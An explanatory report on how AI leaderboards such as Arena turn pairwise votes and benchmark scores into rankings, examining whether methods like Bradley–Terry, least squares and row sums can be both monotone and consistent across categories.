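# Can a ranking of AI models be both monotone and consistent across benchmark categories?

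## How AI models are ranked overall and by category

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by measured performance. Most are large language models, programs that answer written requests. The measurements come either from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, or from people who read two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) note in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that leaderboards increasingly influence which models people adopt, and that readers often treat them as stable estimates of true skill.

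Many leaderboards publish a single overall ranking of AI models, meant to cover all categories of work, and separate rankings for categories such as coding, mathematics or writing. Each category ranking is based on data from that category alone.

A ranking of AI models is consistent if a model that ranks above another in every category, such as coding, mathematics and writing, also ranks above it overall. It is monotone if a model's place never gets worse when its results improve and everything else stays the same. László Csató proved that no method of ranking from pairwise results can always satisfy strong versions of both conditions. Whether this is a problem for a particular AI leaderboard depends on its data and on how its makers turn those data into a ranking.

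### Score tables and votes

The simplest data set is a complete table, where every model has a score on every benchmark. The scores here are invented, and the last two columns summarize them in two common ways.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 0.67 |
| B | 50 | 61 | 63 | 58 | 0.83 |
| C | 33 | 59 | 58 | 50 | 0 |

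Real tables often have gaps, because nobody has run a new model on an old benchmark or a developer has published only some of its results. A single gap can change the ranking. If C's coding score is missing and we average its other two scores, its mean rises from 50 to 58.5. This puts C above B, even though B beats C on every benchmark in the original table. Ranking models from a table with gaps therefore requires some assumption about the missing scores. One approach is to use a fitted capability index, which estimates a single underlying ability for each model from the available scores.

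The most prominent source of pairwise votes is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. The votes give each model a record of wins and losses against opponents that may have been strong or weak, rather than a score of its own.

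Votes can also be complete, meaning that every pair of models has been compared equally often. Arena's votes are far from complete. On 22 November 2026, the text board of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. If those votes were spread evenly over the 90,951 possible pairs, each pair would have about a hundred. But Arena retires older models from its battles, so Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader that day, is very unlikely to have been compared with LLaMA 13B, a 2023 model near the bottom of the list.

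### From data to a single order

When the table is complete, the obvious way to rank models overall is by mean score. In the invented example, A leads with 70, almost entirely because of its coding score. The mean win rate ignores the size of the leads. It is the share of the other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. A beats both rivals in coding but only C in mathematics and writing, so its mean win rate is (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 0.67. B beats only C in coding but both rivals in the other two, so it ranks first with 0.83. The mean score treats a point in coding as worth the same as a point in writing, while the mean win rate doesn't require comparing points across benchmarks.

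Votes call for something else. A plain count of wins minus losses, the row sum, rewards a model for having met weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a single number, its strength θ, and makes the chance of winning a vote depend only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

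Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change these chances, so the scale needs a fixed point. Oyarhoseini and colleagues, for instance, set one model's strength to zero. Fitting then means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins, summed over all its votes, equals its actual number of wins. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's strength more than a win over a weak one, because the formula gave it a lower probability.

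The fit also estimates results for pairs of models that never met. If A beat B in three votes out of four, and B beat C in three out of four, the fit multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1. This gives A odds of 9 to 1 against C, or a 90% chance of winning, without any votes between them. Arena needs this kind of inference to put 427 models on one scale. It is also the most vulnerable part of the method, because it assumes that a single number per model is enough.

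Leaderboards usually print strengths in Elo points, after the rating system used in chess. On that scale, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, explain, a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. With ratings *R* in Elo points the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

and one unit of θ comes to about 174 points. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger model 10 chances in 11, or 91%. A gap of 100 points gives it 64%. On Arena's text board of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon stood at 1,527, seven points ahead of the next entry, which works out at a 51% chance of winning a vote between the two. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305, its chance was 78%.

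On the Elo scale, a 50-point gap gives the higher-rated model a 0.57 chance of winning. Moondra and colleagues put the chance at 0.53 because they divided 50 by 400 and then used *e* as the base instead of 10.

How well a Bradley–Terry fit predicts new votes depends on how evenly the existing votes are spread across models. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on two crowdsourced datasets, one from Chatbot Arena. The researchers gave each system part of the votes and compared its ranking with the win rates in the rest. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when those numbers were uneven.

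### How Arena computes its rankings

Arena adopted the Bradley–Terry method in December 2023. Arena says it chose the method because it has long been used for pairwise comparisons, is quick to compute, and is easy to extend with further terms. The code is public, in a package that is used for all the site's leaderboards, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

Each board shows the overall ranking by default, and readers can switch to a category or an occupation (Arena, 2026). Arena fits the overall ranking to the votes from all categories together, ignoring the category labels, so it is a pooled ranking and not an average of the category rankings. The site ranks models within a category by applying the same method to the conversations in that category alone, according to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*. On 22 November 2026, the Software & IT Services ranking used 3,086,586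 votes, a third of the text total (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led that ranking too, by one point.

The categories overlap. Labels describe a request's subject, language, length or difficulty, and a request can carry several labels or none. A long mathematics problem in French, for example, belongs on at least three boards. The categories therefore do not divide the votes into separate groups, and their vote counts do not add up to the overall count.

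The category boundaries are also imprecise. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* describes how the site wrote a checklist for each category and had a language model apply it to about two million requests, with simpler rules for coding and for languages. When Arena introduced its creative writing category, the classifier agreed with the reference labels on 96.1% of requests, but only 66.7% of the requests it put in the category belonged there. In October 2025 Arena tightened its coding rule to exclude text that merely looked like code, such as markdown, and applied the new rule to old votes as well, so a category's ranking can change without any new votes.

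Before and during the fit, Arena makes several adjustments, most of them dated in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Since July 2025 the site has used an improved scheme for weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models meets. New models have few votes and retired ones can gain no more, so without weights the pairs that met most often would dominate the fit. Moondra and colleagues give the weight as one divided by the pair's share of all votes, so a pair with ten thousand votes counts as much in total as a pair with a hundred. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* asserts that the weights keep the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. The weights also add statistical noise and widen the confidence intervals. Because the weight depends only on the pair, it does not change the mix of subjects within a pair's votes, even if most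 of them are about code.

Style control corrects for voters' taste for long and heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced it in August 2024 with four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The fit estimates each feature's effect on votes separately from the models' strengths. Arena reported that with style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In August 2025 the site made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard because, it said, style works differently there. This implies that style control is the default for ordinary chat.

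Arena added two more corrections in May 2026. It had begun turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena found that votes in these battles were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had been answering before. The fit for the text, vision, search and document boards now includes a term for each bias.

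Arena filters votes at an even earlier stage. It keeps only a limited number of copies of very common requests. When it strengthened this filter in July 2025, the filter removed about 10% of votes. Arena also drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, and since September 2025 it has dropped votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

Each model gets a score with a confidence interval. Arena also lists a raw rank, which follows the scores and has no ties, and a rank spread, which is the range of places the model could hold given all the models' intervals. Requirements about which model should rank above another apply to the raw ranking. When two models' scores are only a point or two apart, their order in that ranking may be little more than chance.

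### Combining categories and combining entries

The word "aggregation" covers two operations on data like these.

A leaderboard combines categories when it makes one ranking of the same models from its coding, mathematics and writing data. The operator may pool the votes and fit one set of ratings, as Arena does, or compute a number for each model in each category and then average. Either way, we can ask whether the overall ranking keeps any order that all the categories agree on.

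Combining entries changes the list being ranked. The top fifteen entries on Arena's text board on 22 November 2026 came from three companies: eight from Anthropic, four from Google and three from Meta. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared twice, at 1,503 in its "High" setting and at 1,496 without it. Someone who cares about models and not settings might merge those two, and someone choosing a supplier might merge all eight of Anthropic's. Arena makes such decisions routinely. In September 2025 it listed versions of the image generator Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them. A few days later it began deleting the rare battles in which a model was matched against itself through two connections to the same system. Merging also raises the question of whether the order of Google's and Meta's models should change when someone combines two of Anthropic's entries.

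Csató (2019), *Journal ranking should depend on the level of aggregation*, takes up that question for academic journals. It treats citations as match results, so a journal scores against another when the other cites it. Merging two journals means adding up their citations to and from every other journal and deleting the citations between them. Invariance to merging, which Csató calls "invariance to aggregation", requires that this not change the order of the remaining journals. The other requirement, self-consistency, goes back to Pavel Chebotarev and Elena Shamis. It requires a journal to rank at least as high as another if its results are at least as good against opponents at least as strong, and strictly higher if any result or opponent is strictly better. The opponents' strength is determined by the ranking itself.

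No ranking method meets both requirements. This holds even if every journal has the same number of comparisons and no pair has more than one, so tidier data are unlikely to help. Under any self-consistent method, the order of two journals can depend on whether two others have been merged. Csató explains that merging changes only the citations of the merged journals, while self-consistency makes each journal's rank depend on the quality of its opponents, and so on the whole network.

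The same article also defines the sum of two ranking problems, which combines citation tables for the same journals from two different years, or from authors in two countries, by adding them cell by cell. A leaderboard does this when it pools coding votes with writing votes. The article uses the sum only to state self-consistency exactly. In work on paired comparisons from the same period, Csató studied how adding the tables affects the order. There, self-consistency conflicts with the requirement that two models ranked in the same order in every category keep that order overall.

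## What it means for a ranking to be monotone

Better results should never lower a model's rank. A model's results can improve because it wins a vote it had previously lost or because it wins a vote that was not in the data before. We can also leave the data unchanged and ask whether a model with better results than another ranks above it.

Result monotonicity means that improving one of a model's results, with all else fixed, never lowers it relative to any other model. The added-win condition requires the same when a model gains a new win instead of a better result in an existing comparison. Self-consistency, which Csató required of journal rankings, compares two models within one set of data and requires the one with better results against stronger opponents to rank higher.

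### Three ways to rate models from votes

Count each vote as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, with 0 for a tie. Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of votes between models *i* and *j*, and let $r_{ij}$ be the sum of *i*'s results in those votes. The row sum is then

$$s_i = \sum_j r_{ij}$$

or wins minus losses.

Unlike the row sum, the least squares rating allows for the strength of opponents. Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, traces it to work by Thurstone in 1927 and Horst in 1932. The method treats each result as a rough measurement of the difference between two ratings, and chooses the ratings *q* with the smallest total squared error. At the minimum, every model satisfies

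$$\sum_j m_{ij}(q_i - q_j) = s_i$$

Dividing by the number of votes that *i* took part in shows that a model's rating equals the average rating of its opponents, counted once per vote, plus its own average result. Csató fixes the scale by making the ratings sum to zero. The solution is unique if a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. With complete data, where each pair of *n* models has met *m* times, the solution is $q_i = s_i/(mn)$, so least squares gives the same order as the row sum.

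Bradley–Terry strengths satisfy a similar equation. In symbols, the balance between expected and actual wins at the best fit is

$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,P(\theta_i - \theta_j) = w_i$$

Here *P* is the Bradley–Terry chance of winning for a given difference in strength, and $w_i$ is the number of *i*'s wins, counting a tie as half a win. A finite fit exists only if the models cannot be split into two groups such that no member of one group ever beat or tied a member of the other. For instance, if one model has won all its votes, raising its strength always improves the fit. A common remedy is a Gaussian prior, which pulls all strengths slightly towards zero.

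The three methods differ in which demands they meet:

| Method | Result monotonicity | An added win never hurts | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum | yes | yes | no |
| Least squares | yes | no | yes |
| Bradley–Terry | yes | yes | yes |

Self-consistency is usually the hardest of the three properties to meet, but it does not imply the other two. Least squares, for example, is self-consistent, but a win can lower a model's ranking.

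### When one result improves

Ranking by row sum is monotone, because turning a model's loss into a win raises its row sum by two, lowers its opponent's by two and leaves all others unchanged.

For least squares, suppose that *i*'s result against *j* improves by an amount δ. The numbers of comparisons stay as they were, so the only changes on the right-hand side of the equations are that $s_i$ goes up by δ and $s_j$ goes down by δ. Write $\Delta_k$ for the change in model *k*'s rating. Subtracting the old equations from the new ones gives

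$$\sum_l m_{kl}(\Delta_k - \Delta_l) = \begin{cases} \delta & k = i \\ -\delta & k = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These are the equations of an electrical network. Each model is a node, each vote is a wire of resistance 1 between two nodes, and $\Delta_k$ is the voltage at node *k*. A current δ enters at *i* and leaves at *j*. At every other node, the voltage is the average of the neighbours' voltages, weighted by the number of wires, and at *j* it is below that average. The highest voltage must therefore be at *i* and the lowest at *j*. This means the rating of *i* rises at least as much as any other model's, so no model rated below *i* can overtake it.

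Suppose models A, B and C have each met one another once, and A's result against C improves by 1. In the equivalent electrical network, two thirds of the current flows directly from A to C and one third flows through B. A's rating therefore gains 2/3 on C's and 1/3 on B's.

The same argument applies to Bradley–Terry. As the vote changes gradually from a loss to a win, the strengths move according to the network equations above, except that the connection between *k* and *l* has conductance $m_{kl}\,p_{kl}(1-p_{kl})$ instead of $m_{kl}$, where $p_{kl}$ is the fitted chance that *k* beats *l*. Each vote adds the most conductance when the two models are evenly matched, and little when they are very unequal. The conductances stay positive throughout the change, so the voltage is always highest at *i*. Result monotonicity follows, provided that the fit is finite before and after the change.

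*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) contains a related theorem for a family of such models with a Gaussian prior. If some of an AI model's results improve and the set of compared pairs stays the same, its score does not fall. A monotone ranking requires slightly more, because a model whose score rises can still lose its place to one whose score rises more. The network argument rules this out.

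Some methods that learn from the same kind of votes fail conditions similar to result monotonicity, even though it may look like a weak requirement. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, studied methods that train language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They observed that training on a preference for one answer could make the model less likely to produce that answer. Under mild assumptions, they still proved a weaker property, which they call local pairwise monotonicity. A leaderboard avoids much of this trouble because each AI model has its own rating. In a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so adjusting them to favour one answer also shifts the others. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) looks for methods between these extremes. It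 starts from generalized Bradley–Terry models, which are monotone but cannot generalize to an option that nobody has compared and give it a score of zero.

### When a model wins an extra vote

Leaderboards seldom revise old votes. They mostly add new ones, so the added-win demand is closer to what happens on a working board.

Least squares fails it with only three models. Suppose that A beat B and B beat C, each by a margin of 1. Ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C fit both results exactly. Now suppose A also beats C by a margin of 1. Every pair has now been compared, so each model's rating is the sum of its margins divided by three: 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C. A's win over C has reduced its lead over B from 1 to 2/3.

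The old ratings implied that A would beat C by 2. A vote can only record a margin of 1, so the win counts as a disappointment. In general, if *i* has a rating lead $g = q_i - q_j$ and the two meet again with result *r*, the lead changes by

$$(r - g)\,\frac{R}{1+R}$$

where *R* is the resistance between *i* and *j* in the network of old votes. In the example *g* is 2, *r* is 1 and *R* is 2, so A's lead over C falls by 2/3. Any win over a model more than one point behind has this effect, and the fall can cost the winner its place. Add a model D that has met only B, winning 19 votes out of 20. Its average result is 0.9, so it stands 0.9 above B. Before the vote against C, A is first and D second. After A's win, D is first.

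Chebotarev and Shamis, in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, made the same objection to least squares, observing that the method suits numerical margins better than bare wins and losses. If A could have beaten C by 2 but won by only 1, lowering A's rating would be reasonable, but with votes a margin of 2 was never possible.

Bradley–Terry avoids the problem because it predicts a probability, which never exceeds 1, so a win always counts for at least as much as the fit predicted. Even when the fit gives a model a 78% chance of winning, as it does for Gemini 4 Carbon against Granite 4.1 8B, a win exceeds the prediction by 0.22 of a win.

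To prove that no such win can hurt, suppose that *i* wins an extra vote against *j* and we fit the strengths again. Let *G* be the group of models whose strengths rose the most, and suppose that *i* is not among them. When we add up the fitting equations of the models in *G*, votes between two members cancel, since each contributes one expected win and one actual win to the group's total. The group's expected wins against outsiders must therefore equal its actual wins against them.

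But every member of *G* has gained strength relative to every outsider, so the group's expected wins in the old votes have gone up. Its actual wins have not, because the new vote went to *i*, an outsider. If *j* belongs to *G*, the new vote also adds a little to the group's expected wins. The group's expected wins therefore exceed its actual wins, which contradicts the fitting equations. So *i* must be in *G*, and no other model has risen more than *i*.

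The row sum meets the demand trivially, since a win adds 1 to the winner's total and takes 1 from the loser's.

When every result is a win or a loss, a ranking satisfies result monotonicity if an added win never hurts a model (the added-win demand) and an added loss never helps it. This is because changing a loss to a win amounts to deleting the loss and adding a win, and neither step can lower the model. The converse is false, since least squares satisfies result monotonicity but fails at least one of these conditions.

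### The six rules of self-consistency

Result monotonicity and the added-win demand restrict how a ranking may change when the data change slightly. They don't determine how two models should rank in the first place, so a method that ranked all models equal regardless of the votes would satisfy both.

Self-consistency excludes such a method. Csató breaks it down into six rules. Model *i* must rank above model *j* if one of these holds:

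1. *i* has better results against the same opponents.
2. *i* has better results against opponents of the same strength.
3. *i* has the same results against stronger opponents.
4. *i* has better results against stronger opponents.

The two models must share a rank if one of these holds:

5. They have the same results against the same opponents.
6. They have the same results against opponents of the same strength.

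Rule 1 is a special case of rule 2, and rule 5 of rule 6, because a model is as strong as itself. An opponent's strength comes from the ranking itself (hence the name), so we can often apply the rules only by assuming part of a ranking and checking whether it leads to a contradiction.

Csató illustrates this with four objects. A beats B and C, and B and C both beat D, with one vote for each of these pairs. There are no votes between A and D or between B and C.

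B and C each lost to A and beat D, so they tie by rule 5. A beat both B and C, and D lost to both, so A ranks above D by rule 1.

To compare A with B, which had different opponents, suppose that B ranks at least as high as A. First compare A's win over B with B's loss to A. A has the better result, and by assumption its opponent is at least as strong as B's. Then compare A's win over C with B's win over D. The results are equal, but C is stronger than D, since C ties with B, B ranks at least as high as A, and A ranks above D. A has done better than B against stronger opponents, so by rule 4 it must rank above B. This contradicts the assumption, so A ranks above B, and also above C because C ties with B.

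The same argument shows that B ranks above D. Suppose instead that D ranks at least as high as B. B's loss to A matches D's loss to C, and A is the stronger opponent. B's win over D is better than D's loss to B, and D is at least as strong as B by assumption. So B must rank above D, which contradicts the assumption. The only remaining order is A first, B and C tied, and D last.

### Matching opponents one to one

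The formal definition replaces the six rules with a single condition. Split the votes into rounds so that no pair of models meets more than once in a round. Let $r^{(p)}_{ik}$ be *i*'s result against *k* in round *p*, and let $f_k$ be the rating that the method gives *k* on the basis of all the data. Suppose that in every round there is a one-to-one matching *g* of *i*'s opponents with *j*'s opponents such that, for every opponent *k* of *i*,

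$$r^{(p)}_{ik} \ge r^{(p)}_{j\,g(k)} \quad \text{and} \quad f_k \ge f_{g(k)}$$

Then a self-consistent method must give $f_i \ge f_j$, and $f_i > f_j$ if at least one of these inequalities is strict. The four-model example needs only a single round, with the same matchings as above.

Self-consistency constrains the order of two models only if they have taken part in the same number of comparisons, because a one-to-one matching needs equal numbers on both sides. If one model has 10,000 votes and another has 10,001, the condition doesn't constrain their order, even if the first won all its votes and the second lost all of them. Two models on a board like Arena's will rarely have exactly the same number of votes.

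The axiom that Chebotarev and Shamis introduced in 1997, self-consistent monotonicity, was wider. Before matching, one may set aside some of *i*'s wins and some of *j*'s losses as extras. If the remaining results can be matched as before, *i* must rank at least as high as *j*, and strictly higher if there were any extras. This covers the model with 10,000 wins and the one with 10,001 losses. Least squares fails this version. Suppose A has beaten B and C, D has beaten B, and B has beaten C, each once. A has an extra win over D's record, yet least squares puts D first. Csató's narrower version drops the extras, which is why least squares passes it.

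Self-consistency can allow very different rankings even when every model has the same number of comparisons. Csató gives an example with six models in a ring, each compared once with each of its two neighbours. Model 1 beats 6, model 3 beats 4, and the other four comparisons are ties. The natural ranking, with 1, 2 and 3 tied at the top and 4, 5 and 6 tied at the bottom, is self-consistent. So is the ranking that puts 5 first, then 4 and 6, then 1 and 3, and 2 last, even though it places both winners below both losers. In that ranking, 5 is high because it tied with 4 and 6, which count as strong opponents, and their ties with 5 count for more because 5 is high, which is circular but breaks no rule.

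Self-consistency does not guarantee result monotonicity either. Suppose A and B have been compared once, A and C twice, and B and C three times. A, B and C then have three, four and five comparisons, and self-consistency places no constraint on any pair. A method could rank models by least squares but reverse the order whenever all the counts differ. It would be self-consistent, yet on these data a better result could lower a model's rank. Nobody would use such a method, but it shows why the two properties need separate proofs.

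### Which methods are self-consistent

For Bradley–Terry, the proof needs only the fitting equations. Write the equation for model *i* as a sum over its votes:

$$\sum_{\text{votes of } i} \bigl(x - P(\theta_i - \theta_k)\bigr) = 0$$

where *x* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *k* is the opponent in that vote. Each term is the amount by which *i* did better than the fit predicted. Now suppose that we can match *i*'s votes with *j*'s as self-consistency describes, but that *i* has the lower strength. Take any vote of *i* against *k* and the matching vote of *j* against *l*. The result *x* is at least as good for *i*. Because *i* is weaker than *j* and *k* is at least as strong as *l*, the predicted chance of winning is strictly smaller for *i*. So every term in *i*'s sum is larger than the matching term in *j*'s sum. The two sums cannot both be zero. Hence *i* is at least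 as strong as *j*.

If some result or opponent is strictly better for *i*, the strengths can't be equal either, because at least one term would be larger and none smaller. This proves the strict part of the definition. The same proof covers extra wins for *i*, which add positive terms to *i*'s sum, and extra losses for *j*, which add negative terms to *j*'s, so Bradley–Terry also satisfies the wider 1997 axiom. The proof still holds with a Gaussian prior, which adds a term that falls as the model's own strength rises.

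Least squares passes by the same reasoning, with $r - (q_i - q_k)$ in place of each term. The proof fails only for extra results, because an extra win contributes $1 - (q_i - q_k)$, which is negative when $q_i$ exceeds $q_k$ by more than 1.

Both methods use an equation that increases with a model's results and its opponents' ratings and decreases with the model's own rating. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, proved that, for complete data, a method is self-consistent if and only if its ratings solve a system of equations of this kind. Their version of the axiom is stronger than Csató's in one respect, since it also compares a model in one set of data with a model in another.

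The row sum fails because it breaks rule 3. Chebotarev and Shamis give an example with nine judges and four options. Three judges prefer A to B, three others rate A and C equal, and the last three rate B and D equal. The row sums are +3 for A, −3 for B and 0 for both C and D. C and D each have three ties, but C's are with the best option and D's with the worst. Rule 3 therefore requires C to rank above D, but the row sum puts them level. The row sum breaks no other rule, and it satisfies Csató's "weak self-consistency", which omits the strict form of rule 3.

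The example also rules out a much larger class of methods, those that score the options separately for each judge and then combine the nine scores, treating all judges and all options alike. Under such a method, C's tie with A counts the same as D's tie with B, because no single judge has seen how A compares with B. C and D therefore tie again, which violates self-consistency. Csató (2018) proves the corresponding result for tournaments that score each round separately, in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*. A leaderboard that rated coding, mathematics and writing separately and then averaged the ratings with equal weights would have the same problem if different models were compared in different categories.

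Methods that use all the votes together can also fail. In a method T. Wei proposed in 1952, a model's score is proportional to the total score of the models it has beaten, with half credit for ties. Two models with the same wins and ties therefore get the same score, even if one of them has an additional loss. Other methods compute separate scores from wins and losses and then combine them. Chebotarev and Shamis show that every method in a broad class of this kind violates their 1997 axiom.

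Bradley–Terry does well here, and *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014) also found it among the best performers when examining several ranking methods against a larger set of properties.

Arena, however, does not fit the plain version to its votes. It gives equal weight to every pair of models that has met and uses only the pair's win rate. An added win still cannot hurt, because it can only raise the winner's rate against that opponent or start a new pair with a win. But self-consistency no longer holds when each vote counts as a comparison. Suppose X beat K once and split two votes with L, while Y beat K twice and lost once to L, and K ranks above L. Both have two wins and a loss, but Y's second win came against the stronger opponent, so Y should rank higher. Arena instead ranks X higher, because X has win rates of 100% against K and 50% against L, while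 Y has 100% and 0%. The proof for Bradley–Terry still applies if we treat each pair as a single comparison with the win rate as its result, but self-consistency then constrains the order of two models only if they have the same number of opponents, rather than the same number of votes.

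## What it means for an overall ranking to agree with its categories

Result monotonicity and self-consistency each apply to a single set of votes, but checking whether an overall ranking agrees with its categories requires comparing rankings from several sets. The usual requirement is aggregation consistency. If A ranks at least as high as B in every category, A must rank at least as high as B overall, and if A also ranks strictly higher in at least one category, A must rank strictly higher overall.

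Csató (2017), in *On the aggregation of incomplete preferences*, takes this demand from H. P. Young, who used it in 1974 for complete data only, and applies it to data with gaps. Let *T* be the table of coding votes, where $t_{ij}$ is the number of votes that model *i* won against *j*, with half a vote for a tie. Let *T′* be the same table for writing, and let $f_i$ be the rating that a method gives to *i*. Aggregation consistency requires that

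$$f_i(T) \ge f_j(T) \ \text{ and } \ f_i(T') \ge f_j(T') \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f_i(T+T') \ge f_j(T+T')$$

with a strict inequality on the right if either one on the left is strict. Here *T* + *T′* is the table of pooled votes. Adding further categories one at a time extends the rule to any number of them. If a leaderboard averages its category ratings instead of pooling votes, the averages take the place of the ratings on the right.

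### Pairs, winners and whole rankings

Young's condition applies to every pair of models. If one model ranks above another in every category, it must also rank above it overall. A weaker version applies only to the winner, so a model that comes first in both coding and writing must also come first overall. Another version applies only when all categories produce the same full ranking, and requires the overall ranking to match it. The pair version implies both of these, since a winner ranks above every other model and a full ranking is determined by the order of each pair.

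A method that always keeps a ranking shared by every category may not always keep a shared winner. Kemeny's rule, for example, picks the ranking that agrees with the most votes. If one ranking agrees with the most coding votes and the most writing votes, no other ranking can agree with more of the total. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, calls this property reinforcement and reports that Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, used it to single out Kemeny's rule. Lederer also notes that the rule lacks this property when we look only at winners.

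Suppose that in coding A beats B and C by one vote each, and B beats C by four. The order A, B, C fits all three results, so Kemeny's rule picks it. In writing, A beats C by three votes, C beats B by three, and B beats A by two. No order fits all three of these results, so Kemeny's rule picks A, C, B, which contradicts only the smallest margin, B's win over A. When the votes from both categories are pooled, B leads A and C by one vote each, and A leads C by four. Kemeny's rule now puts B first, although A came first in both categories. The whole-ranking version permits this because the two categories rank B and C differently.

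Readers of a leaderboard almost certainly expect the pair version. Most are choosing between a few models they can afford or run themselves, which may be in 40th and 60th place. The winner version doesn't cover that choice. The whole-ranking version hardly ever applies on a board with hundreds of models, because two categories will practically never rank them all in the same order.

### Why counting wins is consistent

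The row sum satisfies the pair version because a model's wins minus losses can be added across categories. If A's row sum is +30 in coding and +10 in writing, it is +40 in the pooled votes. So if A's row sum is at least as high as B's in every category, A's total is at least as high as B's, and it is strictly higher if A leads in at least one category.

When the data are complete, aggregation consistency nearly forces us to use this method. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein consider voters who each name a winner for every pair of options. They prove that only the Borda ranking, which on such data is the row sum ranking, satisfies consistency, a form of monotonicity and two mild conditions. The mild conditions are that the options' names don't matter and that options tie when the votes on every pair cancel out. So for complete data, the row sum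 ranking meets both demands in this report's title.

The additivity proof assumes that every vote belongs to exactly one category. Arena's labels overlap, and this alone can make two models' overall order the opposite of their order in every category. Suppose seven votes compare models A and B. A wins the three on requests labelled both coding and mathematics, while B wins two labelled only coding and two labelled only mathematics. A leads 3–2 in each category but loses 3–4 overall. Unlabelled requests can have a similar effect because they count towards the overall ranking but not towards any category.

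Even with separate categories, a model still tends to get a higher row sum for facing weak opponents. A model that wins 60 of 100 votes against the best models gets +20, while one that wins 80 of 100 against the worst gets +60.

The row sum also depends on how many votes a model has. A model with 5,500 wins in 10,000 votes gets +1,000, while a newcomer with 90 wins in 100 gets +80. For models that lose more often than they win, extra votes at the same win rate lower the row sum. Csató (2015), in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, lists unequal numbers of comparisons among the main difficulties of ranking, and cites the statistician H. A. David's view that no entirely satisfactory method exists when those numbers vary a lot.

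The obvious fix is to divide the row sum by the number of votes, and Csató notes that *Paired comparisons analysis* defines its score this way. The resulting score gives the same order as the win rate, but it is no longer aggregation consistent.

### Simpson's paradox

Here are the invented records of two models, A and B, in chat and coding:

| Model | Chat | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 100 (81%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 351 of 1,000 (35.1%) |
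| B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 749 of 1,000 (74.9%) |

A has the higher win rate in both categories, yet overall it trails by almost 40 percentage points. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because both models win far more often in chat than in coding, and B received mostly chat requests while A received mostly coding requests. Each overall rate is an average of the model's two category rates, weighted by its own mix of votes:

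$$\text{A: } 0.1 \times 81\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 35.1\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 29\% = 74.9\%$$

The one-point leads in the table could be due to chance, since the standard error of A's chat rate alone is about four points. But the paradox doesn't depend on noise. With a hundred times as many votes in the same proportions, both leads would be more than twice their standard errors, and the reversal would be the same size.

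The row sum avoids the reversal by putting B ahead in both categories as well as overall. In chat, A scores +62 and B scores +540, and in coding, A scores −360 and B scores −42. The row sum is consistent here only because it already ranks the models by their number of votes within each category.

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't prevent this reversal. If all 2,000 votes were against the same opponent, the fit would rank A and B by their win rates. A would lead B by 11 Elo points in chat and 8 in coding, but trail by 297 in the pooled ranking. Arena's weights wouldn't change this, because they depend only on which two models are being compared.

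If a site picks pairs of models at random regardless of the request, models active in the same months should receive similar mixes of requests. Models from different periods are more likely to have received different mixes. For example, if visitors now ask for more code than they did two years ago, a retired model's record still reflects the older mix.

### Equal exposure and order preservation

Now suppose that both models receive the same share *w* of their votes from chat and keep their win rates in each category. A's overall rate is then 81*w* + 30(1 − *w*) percent and B's is 80*w* + 29(1 − *w*) percent. A leads by one point for any value of *w*, so the reversal disappears. With half the votes from each category, for instance, A has 55.5% and B has 54.5%.

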